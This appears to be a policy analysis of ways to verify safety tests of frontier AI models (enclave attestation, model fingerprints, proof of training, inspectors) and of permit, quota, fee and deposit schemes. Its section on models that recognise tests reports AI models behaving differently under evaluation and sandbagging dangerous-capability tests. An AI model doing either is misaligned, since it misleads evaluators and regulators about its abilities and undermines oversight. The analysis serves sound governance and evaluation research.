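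In the Google pilot, the company developed the model, owned the machine, and supplied the services that signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this meant placing more trust in Google. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and AVERI accepted that it could neither inspect all of it nor confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI staff also graded the answers, so the score depended on their work as well as on the enclave. These compromises seem reasonable for a pilot meant to keep test questions out of Google's training data, but they would matter more if a regulator suspected the developer of cheating.

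Ordinary software mistakes can also defeat an enclave. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an audit found 28 problems, eight of them serious, in a system WhatsApp built to process private messages in enclaves. In one case, the system loaded some settings after computing its hashes. A malicious employee could have used those settings to make the enclave load hostile code without changing the attestation.

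Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that faking the result would require breaking every enclave. But the model and the questions would then be on every machine, so an attacker could steal them by breaking just one.

### Matching the tested model to the one in service

Schnabl and colleagues also designed a way for users to check that they are getting the tested model. The developer runs its public service inside an enclave, which fetches the test record from the public log, computes the loaded model's fingerprint, and stops if it differs from the one in the record. If they match, the enclave signs each answer together with the user's prompt, the model's fingerprint and the test score. A user who receives a dangerous answer can take the signed answer to a regulator.

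This works only if the developer serves the model from enclaves. If Larkfield uses ordinary machines, outsiders have to trust its claim about which model is running. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether a developer's own labels could identify the model instead. They analysed 69,600 observations of the identifier that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers, covering six model names over two months. None of the names, including those with a fixed date, referred to one configuration consistently enough to identify it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable and withdrew it within four days, without changing the model's name. Researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their results still applied.

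An exact fingerprint of a model changes with every update, so a developer that adjusts the weights almost every week would need a new attestation each time. Comparing fingerprints also doesn't show whether an update fixed a small fault or added a dangerous ability. The law would therefore have to specify which changes require a new test.

Schnabl and colleagues offer a partial solution for compressed models. An enclave can compress the model itself and sign a statement linking the fingerprints of the original and compressed versions. The certifier could then test the small version while the developer offers the large one. But the two may behave differently. In their experiment, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a standard knowledge test, while a less compressed version scored 58.9%. Compression could also remove a dangerous ability, and the certifier would then miss it in the original.

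A model's parameters also don't fully determine its behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis count the developer's standing instructions, search tools, misuse filters and serving software as part of the configuration. Larkfield could pass a test with a strict filter, then remove the filter without changing the model's fingerprint. An attestation should therefore cover the whole configuration, although it would then go out of date even faster.

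Regulators can also send the tested model and the public service the same prompts and look for differences in the answers. This doesn't require the developer's cooperation, but Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a developer could tune a changed model to give the tested model's answers to prompts the developer expects. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists such techniques among its research priorities because their limits are poorly understood.

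A stricter arrangement would keep a model encrypted until the hardware proved that it met certain conditions. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for this in September 2026. The developer encrypts the weights, and a separate service releases the key only to an enclave that meets the developer's conditions. Help Net Security describes the standard as a way to protect developers' models from customers, but a regulator could add a valid test certificate to the conditions. That would help when Larkfield gives its model to other companies to run, but it would do little to control Larkfield itself, which has an unencrypted copy.

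### Matching the tested model to the training run

Larkfield could give the certifier an older, weaker model and keep the new one for its own staff. The attestation would be genuine, and there would be no public service to compare the fingerprint against. Somebody also has to establish which model the 87-day run on Tarn's chips produced.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a method based on saved snapshots of the model:

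1. Built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, with the data, the settings and checkpoints from along the way.
3. An inspector reads the snapshots from a random sample of chips and asks the developer for the transcript that accounts for each one.
4. The inspector and the developer securely check whether training according to the transcript would have produced the snapshot. They can do this by starting from a checkpoint and repeating a small part of the training.

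The sample can be small. If a fraction *p* of the chips were used in a hidden run, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a run that used 1% of a provider's chips, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including one. This assumes that the chips took accurate snapshots during the run and that the provider's inventory lists every chip. To check the inventory, Shavit would also track chips from the factory onward.

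Once the inspector has accepted the transcript, the fingerprint of its last checkpoint identifies the model the run produced. The certifier can then insist on testing a model with that fingerprint, or ask for the transcript of any later training.

Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved problems, and much of it still isn't ready. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Repeating a calculation on parallel chips can give slightly different results, so the inspector has to decide how close a match must be. A dishonest developer could also try to build data and code that make a false transcript look right. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tests for this kind of forgery among the research still needed, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists proof of training among its priorities.

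Larkfield could avoid repeating any training by doing the whole run inside enclaves, which could sign a record of the run as it progressed. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% when they trained models of about 40 billion parameters on eight protected chips. If 10% held for Larkfield's 40,000 chips, the run would take about nine days longer and cost an extra $17 million in rent. The slowdown could be larger, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines.

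### Cryptographic proofs

A developer can in principle prove a test result without a special chip by using a zero-knowledge proof. The developer runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that a model with a given fingerprint gave particular answers to particular questions. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the model's parameters. The checker has to trust the mathematics and the software, but not a chip manufacturer, a data centre or the developer.

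These proofs would be the best evidence if they weren't so slow. Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower than their own method, which was already about a hundred times slower than a GPU. In 2023, Shavit ruled them out for training because they could not scale to the largest models. Even a thousandfold slowdown would make a one-hour test take about six weeks. Proofs may be practical for small models, or for a small component such as a filter, but a law could not yet require them for a frontier model.

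### Inspectors and witnesses

Human inspectors are available now. An inspector could watch Larkfield's engineers load the model and stay until the test ended. The inspector could also choose the questions and compute the model's fingerprint on their own equipment. The certificate would depend on the inspector's competence and independence, which raises the same concerns about pay, access and staffing as embedded evaluation.

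Baker and colleagues consider how people and technology could reinforce each other. They divide verification into four tasks: confirming how the developer produced a model, confirming that the model has the required properties, accounting for all the computation in known data centres, and looking for hidden ones. A protected test mainly helps with the second task. They then propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four:

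| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep protected records of what they ran | Unsolved technical problems; states may distrust the supplier |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Inspectors repeat parts of the declared work and use readings such as power to see whether anything is missing | Needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
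| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Other countries can't easily check it |

Security features in the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, while inspectors could add some kinds of taps and sensors to chips already in use. But Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get round all three of these technical layers until research advances considerably. The other three layers need little preparation, though their effectiveness is uncertain. Baker and colleagues were considering agreements between rival states, where a government might help to hide a violation. A regulator checking a company in its own country has an easier job, because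 it can demand records and prosecute people who lie. A fake safety test would probably also need several accomplices, since testers, engineers and managers would all expect to see results.

An inspector can also notice that a test is too easy or that the testers gave up early, which a fingerprint would not show. Inspectors and enclaves therefore work best together. The enclave records which model and questions the testers used, and the inspector judges whether they were the right ones.

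### Genuine results that mislead

A developer can get a valid attestation for a worthless test, because an enclave would sign the result of fifty easy questions just as it would sign the result of a month of expert work. Tarn could reject tests that the certifier had not registered, but someone with expertise would still have to decide which tests to register.

A developer could also take a good test repeatedly and report only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a study of a public leaderboard, which found that one company had tried 27 private variants of a model and published the one that scored highest. Each of those results could have had a valid attestation. Enclaves could prevent this if the questions were secret and the software published every score automatically, because the developer could not practise in private.

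Keeping the questions secret also improves the test, because it helps keep them out of training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. A model trained on the answers to a knowledge test will look more capable than it is, and one trained on the prompts in a safety test may have learned to refuse those prompts and little else.

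A test can still miss an ability the model has. Testers with more time, better tools or more computation per answer might get the model to do something it failed to do before, and users may discover new techniques after the model's release. An attestation can record how much effort the testers made, but a low score shows only that they did not find the ability with that effort.

#### Models that recognise a test

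Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 for evidence of this during an audit. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct a test result for this effect.

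A model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic says that models could do this on their own or because a person instructed them to. If a model sandbagged in an enclave, the fingerprint would be correct, the questions secret and the score genuine, but the score would still understate the model's abilities. A sealed machine with no internet connection might also make it easier for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

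Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic by basing some on records of real internal work. It has also examined a model's internal activity for signs that the model has recognised a test. The experiment with GLM-5.1 suggests that an outside certifier could do the same inside an enclave, without removing the weights, if it accepted the slowdown. But Anthropic concedes that its ways of measuring this awareness are imperfect, and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Monitoring a model after release may not make up for unreliable tests either. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

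### Which questions each method can answer

| Method | What a regulator must trust | Readiness in late 2026 | Did a test take place? | Was it a good test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test in an enclave | The chip manufacturer, the software and the security of the building | Pilots on single machines | Yes, on a model with a known fingerprint | Only helps by keeping the questions secret |
| Service from an enclave | The same | Prototype with a small model | Shows whether users get the tested model | No |
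| Snapshots and repeated training | The chips' built-in software and the inventory of chips | Research design | Shows which model to test | No |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the software | Too slow for frontier models | Yes | No |
| Inspectors | Their competence, independence and access | Available now | Yes, if they watch it | Partly, as an expert opinion |

None of these methods can determine whether a result was acceptable. An enclave can check that a score is below a limit, but people have to choose the limit. Tarn could reasonably refuse service over a missing signature or a fingerprint that doesn't match, since both are matters of fact. It should let the certifier choose the tests and the regulator set the limits.

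## Tradable compute permits and testing credits

Under the duty described so far, every covered run needs its own test certificate, and the provider withholds chips from a run that lacks one. A government could instead put a price on risky computation and let companies trade. It could cap the computation available for large training runs and make developers buy permits for their share. Alternatively, it could set each compute provider a quota, requiring a fixed percentage of the computation it sells for large runs to go to tested models, and let providers that fall short buy credits from those with a surplus. Some published work advocates the permit design, but nobody seems to have proposed the quota design, which comes from energy law, for AI.

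### Permits weighted by risk

Joel Christoph (February 2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, sketches a permit scheme that rewards safety work. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and signs of capability, and cap the total computation for those runs in a given period. It would auction permits for that amount, and developers could trade them. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards and the scope for misuse, and their findings would set a multiplier:

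permit units needed = FLOP × risk multiplier

Random audits and escalating penalties would reinforce this. Christoph wants compliance to cost less than evasion, since he doesn't expect the regulator to watch every run.

He gives no scale for the multipliers and no prices, so the figures here are invented. Suppose Larkfield next plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and its rival Brackwater plans one the same size. Brackwater has good safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5, while Larkfield's multiplier is 1.5. The cap is 3 × 10^26 permit units, and permits cost $20 million per 10^25 units. The table gives computation and permits in units of 10^26.

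| | Planned FLOP | Multiplier | Permits needed | Cost of permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackwater | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | $200 million |
| Larkfield now | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | $600 million |
| Larkfield with better safeguards | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | $400 million |

The two runs need 4 × 10^26 units, but only 3 × 10^26 exist. Once Brackwater has bought its share, Larkfield can buy 2 × 10^26, enough for a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If better safeguards cut its multiplier to 1.0, the same permits would cover the whole run. Larkfield would need 10^26 fewer units, worth $200 million, and should be willing to spend up to that much on the improvement. That is a serious incentive, given that renting the chips for the run would cost roughly $280 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.

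The planned runs still add up to 4 × 10^26 FLOP of physical computation, because the multiplier changes only the number of permits. If everybody had a multiplier of 0.5, the same cap would allow 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and with 1.5 only 2 × 10^26. A government that wanted to slow AI development as a whole would need a separate limit.

Larkfield needs its permits before training begins, when nobody can test the new model. Evaluators would therefore have to base the multiplier on Larkfield's earlier models and its plans, then correct it after testing the finished model. If they raised it from 1.0 back to 1.5, Larkfield would owe another 10^26 units for a run it had already completed, and there might be none left to buy.

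Tarn's job would be mostly arithmetic. It would meter the run, multiply the compute used by the figure in the regulator's register, and stop supplying chips when Larkfield's permits ran out. But measurement errors would now cost money, and even with counters on the chips, Tarn's estimate could be off by about 15%. On this run that is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or $60 million of permits at a multiplier of 1.0, and it would lead to legal disputes over utilisation.

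### Who sets the multiplier

For a run of this size, each tenth of a point on the multiplier is worth $40 million, so developers would have as much reason to try to influence the evaluators as to improve their safeguards.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) has a formula that could supply one ingredient of a multiplier. It measures how much expert testing a model has had, and would require larger financial buffers for models with little:

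weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence weight × access weight)

The access weight is 1.0 for testers with full access to the model's weights and internals, 0.7 for those who can fine-tune the model, 0.4 for those who use it remotely with raised limits, and 0.2 for those who can only send it ordinary queries. The independence weight can be any value up to 1.

Suppose outsiders spend 1,000 hours sending ordinary queries to one model, and a developer's own staff spend 300 hours testing another with full access. With access weights of 0.2 for ordinary queries and 1 for full access, and independence weights of 1 for outsiders and 0.5 for staff, the first model scores 200 and the second 150. Raising the staff's independence weight to 0.8 increases the second model's score to 240, which reverses the ranking without any additional testing. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* calls its access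 weights illustrative placeholders, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle them to within 0.1.

The formula also measures only effort. Heavy testing reduces uncertainty about a model but may reveal that it is dangerous, and a multiplier based on testing hours would give the developer its discount anyway. If the multiplier depended on the findings instead, somebody would have to decide how much to charge for a given danger, which again raises the question of how much danger is acceptable.

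In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy scenarios about AI, considered a similar problem. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes a rule under which each company must keep its estimated risk below a ceiling, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe. Several outside assessors would have the same access as employees, and the regulator would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company. The group thinks this would be the best arrangement if it were run well. But it expects companies to press the assessors for low scores, and it worries that a government could use a subjective score to punish a company it disliked, with no way for anyone to prove the bias. A multiplier would have the same weaknesses. Averaging several assessors' estimates would help with individual mistakes, but not if all the assessors depended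 on the same few developers for work.

### A cap on inference, and one on hardware

The permit scheme with the most developed mathematics is meant to reduce companies' energy use, not to verify safety testing. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose capping the power used for inference, and they hope small, efficient firms can earn money by selling spare allowances. They leave training uncapped because they fear that limiting development would damage research.

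Each company would get free allowances every year, and could sell them or save them for later:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is how much computation the company has recently done. The benchmark is the power that an efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can raise it to reward clean energy or lower it to penalise past violations. Dividing a company's allowances by its own power per operation gives the number of operations it can run. With a factor of 1, a company that uses 20% less power than the benchmark can run 25% more operations than before, or sell the surplus allowances. Bornstein and Bedi would give the allowances away because companies might otherwise move abroad. A regulator concerned with safety could lower the assistance factor for developers with poor testing records, giving them fewer allowances,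 much as Christoph would use his multiplier.

Their main result is that companies do less computing under the scheme. In their model, a company performs *x* operations and tries to keep the sum of two costs low: *x*^(−*k*), the loss from having a worse AI system, and *ax*, the cost of the operations at *a* each. The constant *k* describes how quickly more computation improves the system. The best choice is

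*x* = (*k* ÷ *a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

Now let allowances trade at a price *b* per operation. Every operation costs the company *b* more than before, even if it got its allowances free, because it could have sold the one it used. The best choice becomes

*x* = (*k* ÷ (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1))

This is always smaller. If *k* is 1 and an allowance costs as much as the operation itself, the company cuts its computation by 29%.

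The number of allowances doesn't appear in the second formula. The whole reduction comes from the price, which Bornstein and Bedi take as given. In a real market, the price depends on the number of allowances. If companies have more than they need, the price falls to zero and the reduction disappears. Their allocation rule makes a surplus more likely because it ties each company's allowances to its own output, which they deliberately leave uncapped, so the total grows with the industry.

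Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published as part of *AI 2040*, applies the cap earlier, when hardware is manufactured. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes the passage in which countries cap their production of robots and computing hardware, sell permits to the highest bidder, and let companies trade them. The state would pay the revenue out to citizens. Because a company has to buy the permit before it builds anything, evasion is harder than with a tax on finished hardware. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Plan A by AI 2040*, cites an American cap for 2032 equivalent to five billion H100 chips, and finds no obvious rule by which the United States and China would agree to divide such caps. The drawback for safety testing is that a permit to build a chip places no conditions on what the chip is later used to train.

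### Issuing too many permits

If the price of permits collapses, companies that invested in needing fewer of them can lose money, as happened in the EU's carbon market. The market opened in 2005 and requires power plants, factories and some other emitters to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide. That year companies had close to 100 million more allowances than they needed. *Is the EU ETS working?*, by Røine and Hasselknippe, attributes this partly to companies cutting their emissions but mostly to governments being generous with allowances. According to the French research institute Ifri, the price fell from €30 to €10 in April and May 2006, supposedly after information about the surplus leaked, and was below 20 cents the following year. A factory that had bought cleaner equipment because it expected a €30 price had wasted much of its money.

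The European Commission then tightened the cap to 2.08 billion tonnes a year for 2008 to 2012, 10% less than member states had asked for (EWEA, *Commission sets tight EU carbon cap for 2008-2012*, 2007). Even so, prices were well below €10 again in 2015, when the EU decided to create a reserve to absorb surplus allowances (Budín, *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*, 2026). The reserve has operated since 2019 (European Commission, *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025*, 2026). It takes in allowances when there are too many and releases them when there are too few.

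The EU carbon market still has a surplus, which Budín puts at 1.023 billion allowances. The reserve will take in about 190 million of them between September 2026 and August 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*. The campaign group Sandbag also counts allowances in various reserves and arrives at 1.9 billion in its *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026). That total is 1.7 times the emissions the scheme covered in 2025.

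Christoph draws encouragement from this history. Critics declared the market dead, regulators tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme are now about 47% lower, though the recession after 2008 and subsidies for renewable power also helped. He argues that imperfect pricing is still better than none. That argument is good for carbon but weaker for AI. The climate responds to total emissions over decades, so later cuts can make up for a slow start. The reserve began operating fourteen years after the carbon market opened, while Christoph himself thinks governments have two or three years to set the terms for AI.

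An AI regulator would also find it harder to choose the right cap. Emissions from power plants change by a few per cent a year, whereas Erben and colleagues' highest projection of how many models would pass the EU's compute threshold was about 80 times their lowest. In the permit example, if the cap had been 4 × 10^26 units instead of 3 × 10^26, permits would not have been scarce. Their price would have fallen to almost zero, and Larkfield would have saved nothing by improving its safeguards. An unexpected third developer could instead have raised the price sharply.

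Another difficulty is that when developers improve their safeguards, they can lower the price of permits and so reduce their own reward. Carbon markets mostly avoid this because they have thousands of participants. Larkfield expects to save $200 million because permits cost $20 million per 10^25 units, but its own improvement brings demand down exactly to the cap. If it or Brackwater improved any more, there would be surplus permits and the price would fall. A minimum auction price would prevent the worst of this, though a permit with a guaranteed minimum price starts to look like a fee.

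### A market with a handful of buyers

A permit market would work badly with so few frontier training runs, although Belfield counted on their small number to keep regulation light. In the American market for renewable-fuel credits, about 800 participants were active in early 2022, and they made almost 195,000 trades that year. Five developers with two runs each might make ten. Two competitors would set the price of a permit by private negotiation, and a developer asking for permits would reveal the size and date of its next model.

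A developer might also buy permits to keep them from a rival. Brackwater needs 10^26 units, but for another $400 million it could buy the rest of the cap and leave Larkfield unable to train at all. A company with billions in annual revenue might think a year's lead is worth the money. Christoph expects trade to move scarce computation to its most valuable uses, but a company can also be willing to pay a lot for permits it doesn't intend to use.

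The regulator could limit how many permits one company holds, or make them expire. Expiry can destabilize the price, though. In the EU's first carbon trading period, companies generally could not carry allowances over into the next period, so any surplus was bound to become worthless, and the price fell to almost nothing. Letting companies save permits, as Bornstein and Bedi propose, steadies the price. But it would also let a developer save permits for three years and use them all on one enormous training run, which is probably what the regulator most wants to prevent. While a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect in any year, developers need less computation each year to reach a given ability, so the saved permits would produce a more capable model than they could have when they were issued.

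### A quota on compute providers

The quota design puts the obligation on Tarn and its competitors instead of developers. Energy suppliers have lived with such obligations for years.

In the United States, oil refiners and fuel importers must ensure that renewable fuel replaces a certain volume of petroleum each year. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Must Improve Controls and Integrate Its Information System* (2023) explains how they use tradable credits to comply. A company that makes renewable fuel creates between 1 and 1.7 credits for each gallon, depending on the type. The credits stay attached to the fuel until someone blends it with petrol or diesel, after which the owner can sell them separately. A refiner with no blending equipment can therefore comply by buying credits, without handling any renewable fuel. At the end of the year, each refiner hands in enough credits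 to meet its obligation, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) retires them so that nobody can use them twice. The credits traded in 2022 were worth about $38 billion.

Many American states have a similar rule for electricity, and Britain introduced one in 2002. Suppliers must obtain a set percentage of their power from renewable sources. Generators receive certificates for the renewable power they produce, and a supplier that falls short of its target buys certificates or, in many schemes, pays a fixed charge for each missing one. The charge acts as a ceiling on the certificate price.

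A testing quota for compute providers could copy this. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) examines four ways for markets to make AI safer (insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence), and a quota on suppliers is not one of them. No published proposal for such a quota seems to exist, so the following example is only an illustration.

Suppose 80% of the computation that a provider sells for large training runs must go to models with a test certificate. A testing credit covers a fixed amount of that computation. The table is in units of 10^26 FLOP.

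| | Sold to large runs | Tested | Needed for the quota | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Provider B | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Both | 7.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

Provider B buys A's surplus of 0.5 and complies with the law. Exactly 80% of the two providers' combined computation has gone to tested models, while 0.5 units at Provider A and 1.0 at Provider B have gone to untested ones. B's untested 1.0 may be a single run of 10^26 FLOP, large enough for California's law to apply to it.

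Provider B had no reason to turn the customer away, or even to ask why it didn't test. Because the quota counts operations, one very large tested run can also offset several smaller untested ones, whatever their purpose. A provider with a comfortable surplus could advertise that it takes customers without certificates.

### Whether one test can make up for another

Trading works for carbon dioxide because the gas mixes in the atmosphere. A tonne from Poland warms the planet as much as a tonne from Portugal, so it makes no difference who cuts emissions, and the cheapest cuts can come first. Testing credits would measure the total amount of testing across providers, but the danger comes from individual models. If an untested model at Provider B can help somebody make a biological weapon, testing the models of Provider A's customers doesn't reduce that risk.

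Trading also saves money only when compliance costs differ widely between companies. A refiner that would otherwise have to build blending equipment, for example, gains a lot from buying credits. Testing costs vary too, but they are usually small compared with the cost of a frontier run. A market would sell exemptions to the developers willing to pay the most to avoid a test, and those may well be the ones that expect a bad result, or that have a deadline and have noticed something odd.

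Raising the quota doesn't help much, because credits are useful only while the law allows some untested runs. At 100%, no provider can have a surplus to trade, and the scheme reverts to the plain duty to check every run.

There is a reasonable case for allowing testing credits temporarily. If certifiers can handle only eight large runs out of ten, requiring every run to be tested would leave the other two waiting with thousands of idle chips. A quota could start at 80% and rise each year as certifiers hired more people, much as Congress raised the targets for renewable fuel. But if two runs have to go untested, it would be better for the regulator to choose the two it is least worried about than to exempt whichever developers pay the most.

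Christoph's permits are rather easier to defend. Nobody gets a discount without an evaluation, and a sensible regulator would give an unevaluated developer the highest multiplier. Some risks also depend on the total amount of training. More frontier runs in a year mean more models for thieves to steal and less time for everyone else to prepare, and a cap addresses those risks whoever does the training. Christoph writes that "compute is not harm" and presents permits as one layer among several, alongside evaluations and incident reports. If another law keeps unacceptable models off the market, the permits only have to influence decisions about the rest.

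Without such a law, the quota's weakness returns. Larkfield could keep its 1.5 multiplier, outbid Brackwater and train its full 2 × 10^26 FLOP with poor safeguards. The money would go to the treasury or, in Christoph's plan, to auditors and evaluation centres in poorer countries. The latter is a good use for it, but neither would make Larkfield's model safer.

### Credits for work that nobody did

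Fraud is attractive in fuel credit markets because buyers need the credit, not the fuel. The EPA's inspector general counts 13 companies that dealt in almost 339 million fraudulent credits and took in about $87 million from them.

In one crude scheme, Rodney Hailey's company, Clean Green Fuels, sold more than 32 million credits without making or importing any renewable fuel, according to EPA's *Civil Enforcement of the Renewable Fuel Standard Program*. A court sentenced Hailey to more than twelve years in prison. The owner of another company, Absolute Fuels, got more than fifteen. Sixty-eight companies that had bought fraudulent credits paid a total of about $8.1 million in civil penalties.

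In 2014 the EPA finalised a voluntary programme in which outside auditors verify credits. The programme helped in some cases but not all. Auditors had already verified most of the credits from two companies, Gen-X Energy and Southern Resources and Commodities, when a guilty plea in a criminal case led the EPA to warn that the credits were potentially invalid. In 2023 the inspector general found that the EPA still let auditors sell other services to the fuel producers whose credits they checked, and that its computer system didn't stop a producer from claiming more credits than its registered plant could generate.

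In one respect, these frauds are not very worrying for testing credits. Traders exchanged more than 25 billion fuel credits in 2022 alone, so the known frauds were a small share of the market. A few dozen training runs would also be much easier to watch than hundreds of small biodiesel plants. A regulator could compare every testing credit with the provider's meter and the certifier's records, so nobody could copy Hailey by selling credits for a run that never took place.

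By contrast, everyone involved would benefit from a poor test. The developer wants its certificate, Provider A wants a credit to sell, and Provider B only wants a valid number, so none of them loses anything if the test was too easy. An auditor can at least sample biodiesel and confirm that it is biodiesel, but evaluators disagree about what makes a test good. The inspector general's concern about auditors with side business is stronger here, since developers would be paying the certifiers and providers would be profiting from the certifiers' decisions.

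Repairing the damage would also be harder. When the EPA caught Washakie Renewable Energy with 7.2 million invalid credits, it made the company buy and retire the same number of valid ones. Other producers had made the renewable fuel behind those replacement credits, so the environment got roughly what the law had promised. If A's credits turned out to be void, B could buy replacements too, but by then the untested model would be finished and perhaps on sale.

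### Trade above a minimum

The obvious fix is to make the test compulsory and allow trade only above that minimum. Every large run would need its certificate. In the permit example, the law might also bar any developer with a multiplier above 1.0, so that Larkfield could not buy permits instead of meeting the requirement. Once it had reached 1.0, it could choose between paying for permits and improving further. Tarn would check the certificate first and the permit account second, and no balance in the account would make up for a missing certificate.

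Some safety work can reasonably be traded because other companies benefit from it. The AI Futures Project proposes that each frontier company devote a minimum share of its computation to safety research, starting at about 5% and rising to perhaps 25%, with another 70% reserved for serving outside customers. A company could do the research itself or donate the computation to nonprofits. This kind of trade seems harmless because a discovery about how to monitor AI systems is useful no matter whose chips were used to make it. But a test result for Larkfield's model is useful mainly to people who will use that model or be harmed by it.

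Companies would try to pass off ordinary development as safety work. To discourage this, the project would make them publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety share to improve its own models would then be paying for computation whose results its competitors could also use. The project would rely on auditors inside the companies to check the shares, since a provider can't tell from outside what a company's research is for.

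Certified developers couldn't trade the liability protection that Ball proposes to give them, so it would stay with the company that earned it.

### Fees

A fee would give Larkfield the same incentive as the permits and be much simpler to run. At $20 million per 10^25 FLOP, multiplied by the same risk factor, Larkfield would pay $600 million with its present safeguards and $400 million with better ones. The $200 million saving is the same as under the permits. Developers would have no permits to hoard, and the regulator wouldn't have to guess how many runs they will want next year. Larkfield would also know the price when it decides whether to invest in better safeguards, which a factory in the early carbon market did not.

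Tarn could collect the money with its invoices, as a shop collects sales tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a similar surcharge on inference (the use of AI models), collected at the point of sale. They want to protect government revenue and living standards as AI replaces workers, so their charge would not depend on safety.

A fee raises the same dispute over multipliers as permits do, and it doesn't limit total computation. It also lets a rich developer pay and carry on. A fee is probably still a better addition to a compulsory test than permits are, unless the government wants to limit total computation for its own sake.

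### Deposits

Tarn loses its power over Larkfield once training ends, and neither permits nor fees help with that. If Larkfield had paid a deposit before it got the chips, it would still have something to lose.

Bornstein and Bedi discuss this idea briefly, using the example of bottle deposits. Shoppers pay a few extra cents for each bottle and get them back when they return it. In Michigan, 95% of bottles came back after a year of the programme. Bornstein and Bedi suggest that an AI developer could pay a deposit and recover it with interest after a set time if its model had caused no safety problems. That condition seems unwise because a developer could recover its deposit by hiding an accident.

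Under a better design, the regulator would return the deposit once the certifier confirms that the developer has run the required tests on the finished model. Larkfield might place $50 million with the regulator before Tarn hands over the cluster. If Larkfield's cost of capital is 8% a year and it completes the tests within six months, the deposit would cost it at most $2 million, about one day's rent for its 40,000 chips. A developer that skipped the tests would lose the full $50 million. Tarn would only need to check that the regulator had received the money.

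Collecting in advance also protects the public if the developer fails. A Philadelphia refiner went bankrupt in 2018 owing fuel credits and settled with the government. After a fire the next year, it went bankrupt again, owing more credits. The second settlement capped the amount it had to spend on replacement credits at $22 million. An AI start-up that has spent all its money on one training run could be in a similar position.

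A deposit of fifty million dollars would be a minor expense for the largest developers but a serious obstacle for a new one, so the amount should probably rise with the size of the run. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes larger buffers for less-tested models, which is sensible if the regulator can measure testing fairly. The refund should depend on whether the tests took place and met the certifier's standard, not on what they found. A developer that found something alarming and reported it should get its money back, even if the regulator then forbade the release.

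## Developers with their own data centres, affiliated providers and foreign providers

Permits, fees and deposits rely on Tarn to meter Larkfield honestly and to stop supplying chips when the law requires it. Tarn has little reason to cheat, because it owns no part of Larkfield, has other customers and answers to the same regulator. Few companies that supply frontier developers are in that position.

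### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, provides the best public estimates of the computing power that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts every chip into H100 equivalents, based on peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|
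| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Meta's, with perhaps a tenth rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | SpaceX's, with perhaps a tenth rented |

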